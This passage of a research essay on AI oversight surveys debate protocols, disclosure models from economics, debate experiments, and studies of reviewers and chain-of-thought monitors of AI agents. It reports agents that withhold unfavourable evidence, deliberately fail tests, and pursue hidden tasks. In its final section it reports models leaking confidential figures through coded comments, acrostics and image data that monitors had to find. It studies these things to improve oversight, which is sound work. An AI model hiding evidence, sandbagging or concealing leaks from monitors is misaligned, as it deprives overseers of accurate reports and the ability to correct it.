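The refuter can do this because it can check every report. Gezer considers extending the method to debates in which the refuter hides some moves from the prover. Those moves change the positions of the heads, so only the refuter knows what the heads are reading, and it would have to make the reports itself. The prover couldn't check them, and a dishonest refuter wouldn't concede a round over its own lie. Gezer calls this an "information barrier". Because of it, the method can't directly use concessions triggered by false reports, though other kinds of concession might still work.

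The accounts agent is in the same position as that refuter. Only the agent knows what the inbox contained, it makes the report, and its opponent can't tell when a concession is due.

### Rivals who know the same things

The proofs show what a debater could do with perfect play. Economists have instead asked whether interested parties who can hide evidence disclose more of it because they face a rival.

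Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, gave a classic argument that rivalry helps. In their model, the parties can stay silent or be vague, but they can't say anything false. A single party may reveal everything if the judge is sceptical enough. Suppose the manager knows that the agent has evidence and is trying to justify the hold. If the agent shows nothing, the manager can assume that the evidence is the worst possible for the hold. An agent with slightly better evidence would then rather show it, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger level of evidence.

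The judge can be less sophisticated when the parties compete. A manager who takes every report at face value will still reach the decision that full information supports, provided that for every other decision, some party prefers the fully informed decision and can supply the facts that lead to it. Suppose the supplier sent a warning and withdrew it in a second email an hour later. The agent shows the manager only the first email. A critic who has read the inbox shows the second, and the manager releases the payment.

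This argument assumes that the parties have the same information. A critic without access to the inbox has the same motive to expose the omission, but it can't see the second email.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, consider parties who start with no private information and choose what to investigate. Everyone sees the results. The question is whether rivals who compete will reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. The answer is yes, whatever the parties want, when each of them can add any available information to what the others have revealed. (The result concerns equilibria in which the parties don't randomise.)

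A critic that can open the inbox may meet this condition, even if it has never seen the agent's record. A critic that can investigate only the payment system doesn't meet it, because it can't show the emails. The condition depends on what a critic can find out and show, so live access to the environment can satisfy it, as can a copy of what the agent saw.

### Rivals with separate evidence

In most earlier models of rival disclosure, the informed parties have identical information. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives each party its own information. In the held payment example, the agent might have the inbox while the critic has notes of phone calls with the supplier.

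The hold was either right ($\omega=1$) or wrong ($\omega=0$), and everyone starts with the same probability $\pi$ that it was right. The agent wants the manager's final probability that the hold was right to be as high as possible, and the critic wants it to be as low as possible. Each has some chance of finding evidence, independently of whether the other does, and what they find is independent given $\omega$.

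A party that finds evidence can show it or say that it found nothing. It can't alter the evidence, and a party that found nothing can't prove that it found nothing. We can label each piece of evidence by the probability $s$ that the hold was right given that evidence alone. The agent will show evidence with $s$ above some threshold $\hat{s}$ and hide evidence with $s$ below it.

To find the threshold, consider what silence tells the manager when there is no critic. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent finds evidence, and let $F(\hat{s})$ be the chance that evidence falls below the threshold. After silence, the manager should believe that the hold was right with probability

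$$\eta(\hat{s})=\frac{(1-p)\,\pi+p\,F(\hat{s})\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid s<\hat{s}]}{1-p+p\,F(\hat{s})}.$$

The first term in the numerator covers an agent that found nothing, and the second covers one that is hiding something. If neither showing nor hiding carries a penalty, an agent whose evidence lies at the threshold must be indifferent between them. Showing the evidence gives a belief of $\hat{s}$ and silence gives $\eta(\hat{s})$, so $\hat{s}=\eta(\hat{s})$.

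Suppose the prior is 1/2 and $s$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then $F(\hat{s})=\hat{s}$, and the average hidden value is $\hat{s}/2$. Substituting these into the condition gives

$$p\hat{s}^2+2(1-p)\hat{s}-(1-p)=0,\qquad \hat{s}=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

An agent that finds evidence half the time hides anything below 0.414, while one that finds evidence 90% of the time hides anything below 0.240, which is nearly a quarter of what it finds. The better-informed agent shows more because, when it stays silent, the manager is less likely to believe it found nothing.

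Adding the critic changes neither threshold. The agent at the threshold thinks the hold was right with probability $\hat{s}$, and after silence the manager thinks the same, so both would update from the same belief whatever the critic shows. On average, the agent expects the critic's evidence to leave the manager's belief at $\hat{s}$. It expects the same if it shows its own evidence first, so the critic gives it no new reason to speak.

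The same holds with ten critics, whether the parties are on the same side or opposite sides. It also holds for the first speaker when the parties speak in turn, as debaters do. The manager still gains from the critic, who may bring phone notes that the agent would never have mentioned. But a critic with only the phone notes doesn't make the agent any more likely to produce an email that is awkward for the agent.

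### When hiding or showing has a cost

A rival does change what the agent shows if either hiding or showing evidence has a downside for the agent. Hiding the email might lead to a penalty if someone finds it later, for example in a random audit. Showing it might require the agent to redact a document or use up part of a limited debate.

When hiding evidence lowers the agent's payoff, the agent hides it only if silence leaves the manager with a better opinion of the hold than the evidence would. This is true even at the threshold, where the agent is indifferent between hiding and showing. The agent therefore expects any further evidence to move the manager towards the agent's own, less favourable belief. A critic makes silence less attractive for this reason, so the agent shows more. The critic also shows more when the agent does.

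When showing evidence takes effort, the gap reverses. An agent at the threshold has evidence better than the manager's opinion after silence, but not by enough to justify the effort of showing it. The agent expects the critic's evidence to raise the manager's opinion, even though the critic wants to lower it. It can therefore stay silent, and it shows less than it would without a critic.

The uniform example shows roughly how large these effects are when the agent and an opposing critic each find evidence half the time and the cost is worth 0.1 on the manager's probability scale. Solving the conditions in Kartik and colleagues gives the following thresholds, below which the agent hides its evidence.

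| Cost | Agent alone | Agent with an opposing critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

In this example, the critic affects the agent only about a tenth as much as the penalty for hiding emails does. A manager who wanted to see more of the agent's emails would do better to penalize hiding them than to add a critic with other evidence. The figures would differ for a better-informed critic. If the critic could always prove whether the hold was right, any penalty for hiding would lead the agent to show everything.

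In the model, a critic with no chance of finding evidence leads to the same result as having no critic, with or without costs. This agrees with the earlier argument that an objection is uninformative if the critic can't distinguish a true report from an invented one.

When showing evidence reduces a party's utility, adding an opposing party can leave the judge worse off. Kartik and colleagues construct an example with four possible pieces of evidence, which put the chance that $\omega=1$ at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Each party finds evidence 80% of the time, and showing it reduces that party's utility by 0.36. In the best equilibrium with one party, that party shows both pieces that favour it. With two opposed parties, each shows only its most favourable piece, and the judge's expected squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. The increase is small, since a judge with no evidence would have an error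 of 0.25.

Lowering the cost of showing evidence doesn't necessarily help the judge either. In the same example, raising it from 0.36 to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which the judge does as well as with one party. Evidence from AI agents often takes little effort to show, since it may already be in a log, but when the judge has little time, every extra document can still be costly to the side that produces it.

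### When both sides might hold the same evidence

The result that a critic has no effect depends on the two parties having separate evidence. Kartik and colleagues also consider two parties who may find the same item. For example, both might search the same inbox, each with its own chance of finding the one relevant email. If there are no costs and the parties have opposed interests, each hides more than it would alone.

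This happens because, when neither side shows anything, the critic may be hiding an email that supports the hold. The manager therefore thinks better of the hold than if there were no critic and the agent stayed silent. In the uniform example, if the agent and critic are equally likely to find the email, the agent's threshold rises to 0.5. Without a critic, the threshold is 0.414 for an agent that finds evidence half the time and 0.240 for one that finds it 90% of the time.

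When the critic has the inbox too, the agent volunteers less, but the manager sees more because the critic shows what the agent leaves out. The critic's threshold is also 0.5, and it shows everything below that level, so every email helps one side, which shows it whenever it has found it. If each party finds the email half the time, the manager sees it 50% of the time, compared with 29% when the agent is alone. If each finds it 90% of the time, the manager sees it 90% of the time, compared with 68%.

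Milgrom and Roberts would predict that, as both parties' chances of finding the relevant information approach certainty, the two together reveal all of it. So it matters to the manager whether the critic can reliably find what the agent found. A critic that receives the agent's record doesn't have to search for that information.

### When the evidence can be faked

The disclosure results assume hard evidence, which a party can withhold but can't fake. Kartik and colleagues note that also letting the parties make unsupported statements would not change the results, because those statements can't influence the judge. The agent always wants the manager to think well of the hold. If an unsupported statement reliably improved the manager's opinion, the agent would make it whether or not it was true, so the manager would have no reason to believe it.

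If an agent can forge emails, its evidence becomes statements of this kind. It would produce a perfect warning whatever it had found, so the manager would learn nothing from it, and the chance that the hold was right would stay at 1/2. A critic would have no threshold left to move. But a critic who can open the inbox and show the manager what is there can expose the forgery and so restore the value of the agent's genuine emails.

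A judge can sometimes learn from two biased experts whose statements nobody can verify, if the experts' aims depend partly on the facts (Krishna and Morgan, 2001; Battaglini, 2002). But both experts in these models know the facts, so the judge can check each expert's statement against the other's.

In practice, whether an agent's evidence is hard depends on who records it. If the surrounding software logs each tool output and the agent can't edit the log, the log is close to hard evidence of what the agent saw, unlike the agent's own summary. Even a perfect log shows only that an email arrived, not that the supplier wrote it.

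*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the idea of hard evidence to what AI agents can do. An agent can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it can't fake a pass on one beyond its ability. The paper also describes a weak monitor that oversees a stronger agent without observing the facts the agent acts on. The monitor knows the agent's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning, and can set rewards so that the agent takes exactly the action the human would want.

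This is the most favourable result here for an overseer that lacks the agent's observations, and a simple case shows how it can work. Let $\theta$ be the right number of days to hold a payment, which only the agent knows, and let $a$ be the number it chooses. The agent's bias is $b$, so its payoff is $-(a-\theta-b)^2$, and left alone it chooses $\theta+b$. A monitor that knows $b$ can charge the agent $2b$ for each day:

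$$-(a-\theta-b)^2-2ba.$$

This total is highest at $a=\theta$. If the agent tends to hold payments two days too long, a charge of four per day corrects it whether the right delay is three days or ten, so the monitor never has to learn the right delay.

Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of reward schedules from which even a biased monitor, choosing in its own interest, picks one that leads the agent to the right action. But the monitor does this by changing the agent's incentives, and it doesn't establish whether any particular report is true.

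The correction also works only because the agent already cares about the facts and misses the right answer by a known amount. In contrast, the agent in the disclosure models wants the manager to approve the hold whatever the inbox contains. A charge that depends only on the agent's action can make that agent hold fewer payments, or leave it indifferent, but can't give it a reason to hold the right ones. The reward has to depend on what was in the inbox to do that, so someone besides the agent has to find out what was there.

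## What have debate experiments tested?

Researchers test debate by comparing a judge who hears two debaters with a judge who hears one advocate or none. When they withhold a picture or a text, they withhold it only from the judge.

### Hiding the picture or the story from the judge

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues showed an image of a handwritten digit to two debaters but not to the judge, a small image classifier. One debater named the correct digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither debater could alter a pixel, so the revealed pixels were reliable evidence.

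Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%. The dishonest debater had to name its digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%, because the dishonest debater could change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed.

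Both debaters could see the whole image and chose their pixels by searching ahead through possible games. A debater who couldn't see the image would have struggled to make a legal move, because the rules allowed only pixels that weren't black. That rule probably hurt the honest debater too. The judge was especially easy to fool into seeing an 8 or a 9, and revealing a black pixel where an 8 should be white would have exposed the lie.

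Later researchers replaced the image with a short story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over hard comprehension questions about science fiction. Both debaters read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. In the consultancy condition, the judge questioned a single advocate, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

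In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Judges also needed less of the story in debates, where the debaters quoted 3.5% of it on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. The researchers suggest that a judge can trust a claim that an opponent has failed to refute, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations. This works only if the opponent has read the story, and the researchers credit the result to an "equally-well-informed" adversary.

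Debaters who had read the story didn't always use it well. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. For the judge, this was much like having a debater who had never read the passage. But Michael and colleagues examined only the wrong verdicts in this way, so the figure doesn't measure how often an honest debater overlooked something and still won.

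*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gain from AI debaters on stories of the same kind. In the strongest setup, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model chose the most persuasive. Both debaters had the full text, while the judge had none of it.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
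|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

Khan and colleagues also gave the advocates a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. Judges did worse when advocates could present only arguments, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right. A tool like this would help an opponent who hadn't read the story by exposing invented quotations, but it wouldn't reveal passages the other side had left out.

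Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether debate still helps when the debaters have no text that the judge lacks. They used nine sets of questions. In three, both debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no article. The ninth had questions with images, which the judge could also see.

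Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It consistently beat a judge answering alone only when an article was hidden from the judge, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On the five text-only sets without an article, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged copies of itself. On the tasks with an article, judges did best when they read the article themselves.

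Much of the benefit in the story experiments seems to have come from debaters giving the judge evidence, which a critic can't do without having seen that evidence.

### When the judge sees everything

Two experiments from 2026 use no hidden material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. All three see the problem and the proposed solution. Unlike the debaters in the earlier experiments, the critic doesn't have to argue the opposing side.

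The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. For three pairs, judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, although a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7 points for one of them. For the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

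In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when working from the solution alone. The judge also checked what the critic said, for example by running through an input on which the critic claimed the program would fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates.

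Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It also had a small sample of five pairs, and it varied the models' abilities rather than what they had seen. But a lack of evidence, like a lack of skill, can leave a critic no better than the judge. In the held-payments case, a critic that hasn't read the inbox fails the first condition whenever the finance manager hasn't read it either. It also fails the second unless the manager can open the inbox to check the critic's claims, in which case the manager has less need of the critic.

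*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studies debates about general knowledge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The copies had learned the same things in training, and neither had a document to draw on. The judges, who were non-experts or weaker models, chose a statement before and after the debate.

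Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges who heard a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a consultant. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished only about 9 points higher, although the changes differed by almost 19 points. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

In these debates, an opponent could contest a false claim about supersonic aircraft because it had learned about them too, but it wouldn't have learned what was in a company's inbox.

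The table sets out who could see what in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Source material the judge couldn't see | What both debaters saw |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | The image, apart from revealed pixels | The whole image |
| Michael and colleagues | The story, apart from quotations | The whole story |
| Khan and colleagues | The story, apart from quotations | The whole story |
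| Kenton and colleagues, three tasks | The article, apart from quotations | The whole article |
| Kenton and colleagues, six tasks | None | The question, and the image if there was one |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | None | The problem and the proposed solution |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | None | The two statements |

In each of these experiments, both debaters had the same evidence, and the judge was less informed or less capable than they were. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when one debater has evidence that its opponent lacks.

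A direct test would be fairly easy to run with the same stories. One debater would read the story, while the other would get only the question, the two answers and the transcript so far. If judges did about as well as in an ordinary debate, an opponent's skill in argument would matter more than what it had read. If they did no better than with a consultant, most of the benefit of debate would depend on the opponent having read the story. Judges might even do worse, since an opponent with nothing to quote could still be persuasive.

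### Consultancy as debate without an opponent

Consultancy is the limiting case, in which nobody opposes the advocate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, replacing consultancy with debate raised a model judge's accuracy from 54% to 76%. Debate added an opponent who had read the story, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much came from that opponent's access to the story.

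Consultancy gives some indication of how a critic without access to the inbox would fare. The judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies were in much the same position, because they had to question an advocate whose evidence they had not seen. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges chose that answer 40% of the time. In 52% of all wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes succeeded, but the judge had to work out what to ask for.

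A critic might be a better questioner than these judges, who lost points for every extra round, because a model could ask dozens of questions without tiring. But the judges could rely on any passage a consultant quoted being genuine, and a critic may not be able to.

GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. This result may not hold for current models, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its training encouraged it to be honest.

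Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time also makes them less reliable than most working agents. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the advocate defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with an article, that answer was right 88% of the time. A judge who heard only the consultant was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

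On the article tasks, the second effect was larger, and judges were less accurate overall with an opponent than without one. This opponent had read the article, but it had to object every time, even when the first debater was right. If an accounts agent is right about 95% of the time, a critic that must always object could easily do more harm than good, even if it could read the inbox. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were free to agree, which may partly explain why they led to so few wrongful rejections.

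### Advocates who never hear each other

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated some of the changes that come with adding an opponent. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about the same kind of stories before a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo. Besides debate and ordinary consultancy, they tested two setups in which one consultant argued for each answer without seeing what the other had written.

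| Arrangement | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from a single consultant were present before either side could reply to the other. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, also did as well as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either these models were poor at refutation or the judge got little from reading it. A larger model might refute better, so the two points gained from replies could grow.

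Both consultants had read the whole story, and each could quote whatever supported its answer. They were missing only each other's arguments, so the result doesn't show that an opponent can do well without information from the other side.

If anything, the result makes the opponent's evidence look more important. The second advocate was useful mainly because it put a separate case before the judge, with quotations of its own. A critic that hasn't read the inbox can reply to the agent, but replies added little here, and it has no emails with which to build a separate case. (Part of the gain probably had nothing to do with new evidence. For example, averaging the scores for both sides corrects a judge who tends to believe whoever is speaking.)

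By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants learned to quote less and repeat themselves more, and training them didn't make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues think a competing case makes unsupported claims easier to notice. An uninformed critic might have some of the same effect by pointing out that the agent has quoted nothing, but the experiment didn't test that.

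### Teams whose members know different things

Some experiments give different facts to different AI models, but the models are supposed to cooperate. These experiments use a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Each member of a group receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong choice, and some facts that nobody else has. The right choice becomes clear only when the group combines all the facts.

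Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks that divide relevant information among several agents. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an evacuation. One agent knows that the water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge looks usable given either fact alone, but the two facts together rule it out. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

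Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The groups often settled on the option supported by the shared facts before discussing the other facts.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they had every agent post everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Asking the agents to share helped less. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, accuracy was 23.3% in ordinary discussion, 36.7% when the agents knew that their information differed, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily.

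Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer an explanation of when such discussions go wrong. Suppose most of a team has the wrong answer. A member who privately disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public with probability $c$, and then comes to believe it with probability $a$. Members who say what they think may reconsider when they see disagreement, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly this moves them towards the truth. A small minority with the right answer will grow if

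$$(1-c)\gamma>ca,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad c<\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

For example, with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the limit is about 0.55, so the team can recover from a wrong majority as long as its members hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models and found that discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. Agents hid less disagreement when told to answer honestly. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also helped, because the model became less likely to adopt the majority's answer. Models that reasoned shared evidence for their own answer and withheld evidence against it, even though all the agents were on the same side.

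Opposing debaters have different incentives from these teammates, so the failure rates from cooperative teams don't carry over to debate. An agent with an email that justifies the hold has a strong incentive to disclose it. The experiments are more relevant to facts that would weaken the agent's case, such as a second email withdrawing the warning. If models often fail to get facts from teammates who have no reason to hide them, a critic can't count on getting damaging facts from an opponent.

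Li and colleagues came closer to a contest between opponents with different evidence when they told some members of a group to dissent. Each dissenter still had facts that the others lacked. One dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. However, there was no judge, and the dissenter wasn't defending its own answer against a particular opponent. The researchers counted how many agents ended up with the right answer, whereas a debate's success depends on whether an outsider does.

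A critic of the accounts agent has one advantage over the agents in these groups, because it knows there is an inbox it hasn't read. It can ask for particular emails, or demand that the agent produce evidence against its own case. Li and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80%. But each agent in these tasks had only a few facts of its own. An inbox may hold thousands of messages, and the agent would decide which were relevant.

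## How much do critics of AI agents miss when part of the record is hidden?

Debate experiments have given both debaters the same evidence, but studies of automated reviewers have varied what the reviewer sees. A reviewer is a model that reads all or part of an agent's run and reports whether something went wrong. It has no opponent and usually no judge to persuade, so the reviewer studies measure whether a model can find a fault, which a debater must do before it can argue about one.

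### A support desk with planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, a script correctly handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. Each faulty run is a correct run replayed with one step changed, so the tool outputs still come from the simulated shop. The test set had 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, and 100 correct runs.

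Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply unchanged: the agent looks up the order twice and never reads the policy, asks for the policy on a product code it made up, pays a refund without checking eligibility, or refunds more than the policy allows. The other two types change the reply, because the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds a promise it has no basis for.

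Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, first read only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% of runs with a repeated lookup, 34% of those with an invented code, 74% of those with a skipped check and 76% of those with a wrong refund. The 74% can't reflect an ability to catch skipped checks, because the model read the same text whether or not the agent had skipped the check.

The percentages depend on which requests the faults occurred in. Skipped checks and wrong refunds could occur only when the shop owed the customer money, and in those cases the model flagged even most clean replies (23 of 34). The other two faults occurred across all kinds of request, including several kinds for which the model never flagged a clean reply.

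Subtracting the model's overall false alarm rate wouldn't correct for this. It flagged 33% of clean runs, so it would still seem to be 41 points better than chance at catching skipped checks. The study instead compares each faulty run $\tau_i$ with $\tau_i^0$, the clean run it came from. If $\hat y$ is 1 when the reviewer flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, then paired discrimination over $n$ faults is

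$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat y(\tau_i)-\hat y(\tau_i^{0})\right).$$

A reviewer that flags every faulty run and no clean ones scores 1. The model scored 0 on all four types, the same as a reviewer that flags faulty runs exactly as often as their clean originals. The model's objections to those runs would be as uninformative as those of a critic who hasn't seen the accounts agent's inbox.

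The same model then read every step, with instructions to check each one against the shop's procedure. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 55% of the model's flags would be correct at that rate.

### Separating the view from the instruction

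The second test changed both what the model saw and its instructions, so either change could explain the improvement. *trajectory-judge* therefore tested all four combinations, pairing every faulty run with its clean original. The middle columns of the table show paired discrimination.

| What the model saw | Its instruction | Faults that left the reply unchanged | Faults that changed the reply | Clean runs flagged |
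|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

Telling the model to check steps it couldn't see didn't help it catch faults that left the reply unchanged. Showing it the steps helped a great deal, even when it was told to judge only the reply. With that instruction, it flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong refund, but only 32 of the 50 with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 with a repeated lookup. When it was told to check each step, it flagged the remaining runs too.

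When the fault had changed the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference to a model told to check each step. The reply already contained evidence of the fault, though the model often failed to use it.

### Faults that a full view didn't reveal

The model was especially poor at catching invented promises, even when it could see every step. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though nothing else in the run mentioned one. The model went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported a clean run with 92% confidence.

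The critic flagged nine of the 50 runs with an invented promise. These were all eight runs in which the agent promised a voucher as an apology, and only one of the other 42. In at least 11 of the 41 runs it missed, its explanation mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. This is discouraging for the held payment, where the critic's main task is to compare what the agent says with what the agent saw, because a critic given the inbox may still not make that comparison.

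The full view gave no useful help to a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99% of the faults, the highest share of any reviewer in the study, but that measure ignores false alarms. It also named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it had some ability to locate faults even though it couldn't tell which runs had them. The study tried only one prompt with this model, which may partly explain the result.

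The results were also less clear when a model ran the support desk in place of the script. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests, and an automatic rule checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all cases of stopping early. When the same model read only the request and reply, it flagged 11 of those 13, along with 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. When it could read every step, it raised fewer false alarms, flagging four of the 47, but caught only six of the 13 faults. It missed more because in seven runs the agent gave up after looking up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a solution. The sample is small, and the checker can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises. Still, the results suggest that real faults often leave some trace in the reply, which the four planted types could not do.

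In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers of agents doing customer-support and data-science tasks. At each step, the reviewer saw everything the agent had seen and what the agent did next. Human annotators then checked the errors the reviewers flagged. They agreed with the strongest reviewer about where an error was roughly 88% of the time, but with its explanation only about 65% of the time. The annotators looked only at runs where a reviewer had flagged something, so these figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

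A wrong explanation matters more for an opposing debater than for a gate. A gate can block a bad payment even if its reason is wrong, but a debater who gives a wrong reason may lose if the agent can refute it.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning

Many monitoring experiments withhold a different part of the record: the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Baker and colleagues from the same year as evidence that monitors can catch misbehaviour better when they read this reasoning than when they see only actions. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* found the same pattern across a wider set of tests.

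OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of monitor. One sees the inputs and the agent's reasoning. An "action-only" monitor sees the inputs, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. A full-context monitor sees the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The name "action-only" is a little misleading, because that monitor also sees what the agent's tools returned. In the held payment case, it would have read the warning email and lacked only the agent's thoughts about it.

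Those thoughts matter most when the same action could have a good or a bad motive. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does poorly on safety research. From its actions alone, a monitor can't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Similarly, if the accounts agent had privately concluded that the email was a joke and then held the payment anyway, a critic with the whole inbox might see nothing wrong. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to reasoning helped when an agent stated a hidden task in its reasoning but its tool calls showed no evidence of it.

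OpenAI scores its monitors by multiplying the share of bad runs they catch by the share of good runs they pass, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. On average across its tests, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, whether or not the first group also saw the actions.

How much a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning depends on the agent. Astra's reasoning was usually less revealing than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, mostly because it was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra's actions were more revealing, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but monitors found Astra's leaks more easily because it usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image data.

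Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use "uplift" to mean the benefit of seeing an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. They point out that uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitoring actions has become more effective. The Astra results show both effects to some degree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of this kind, but they use different tasks and measures, so no single figure shows how much a critic misses without the reasoning.

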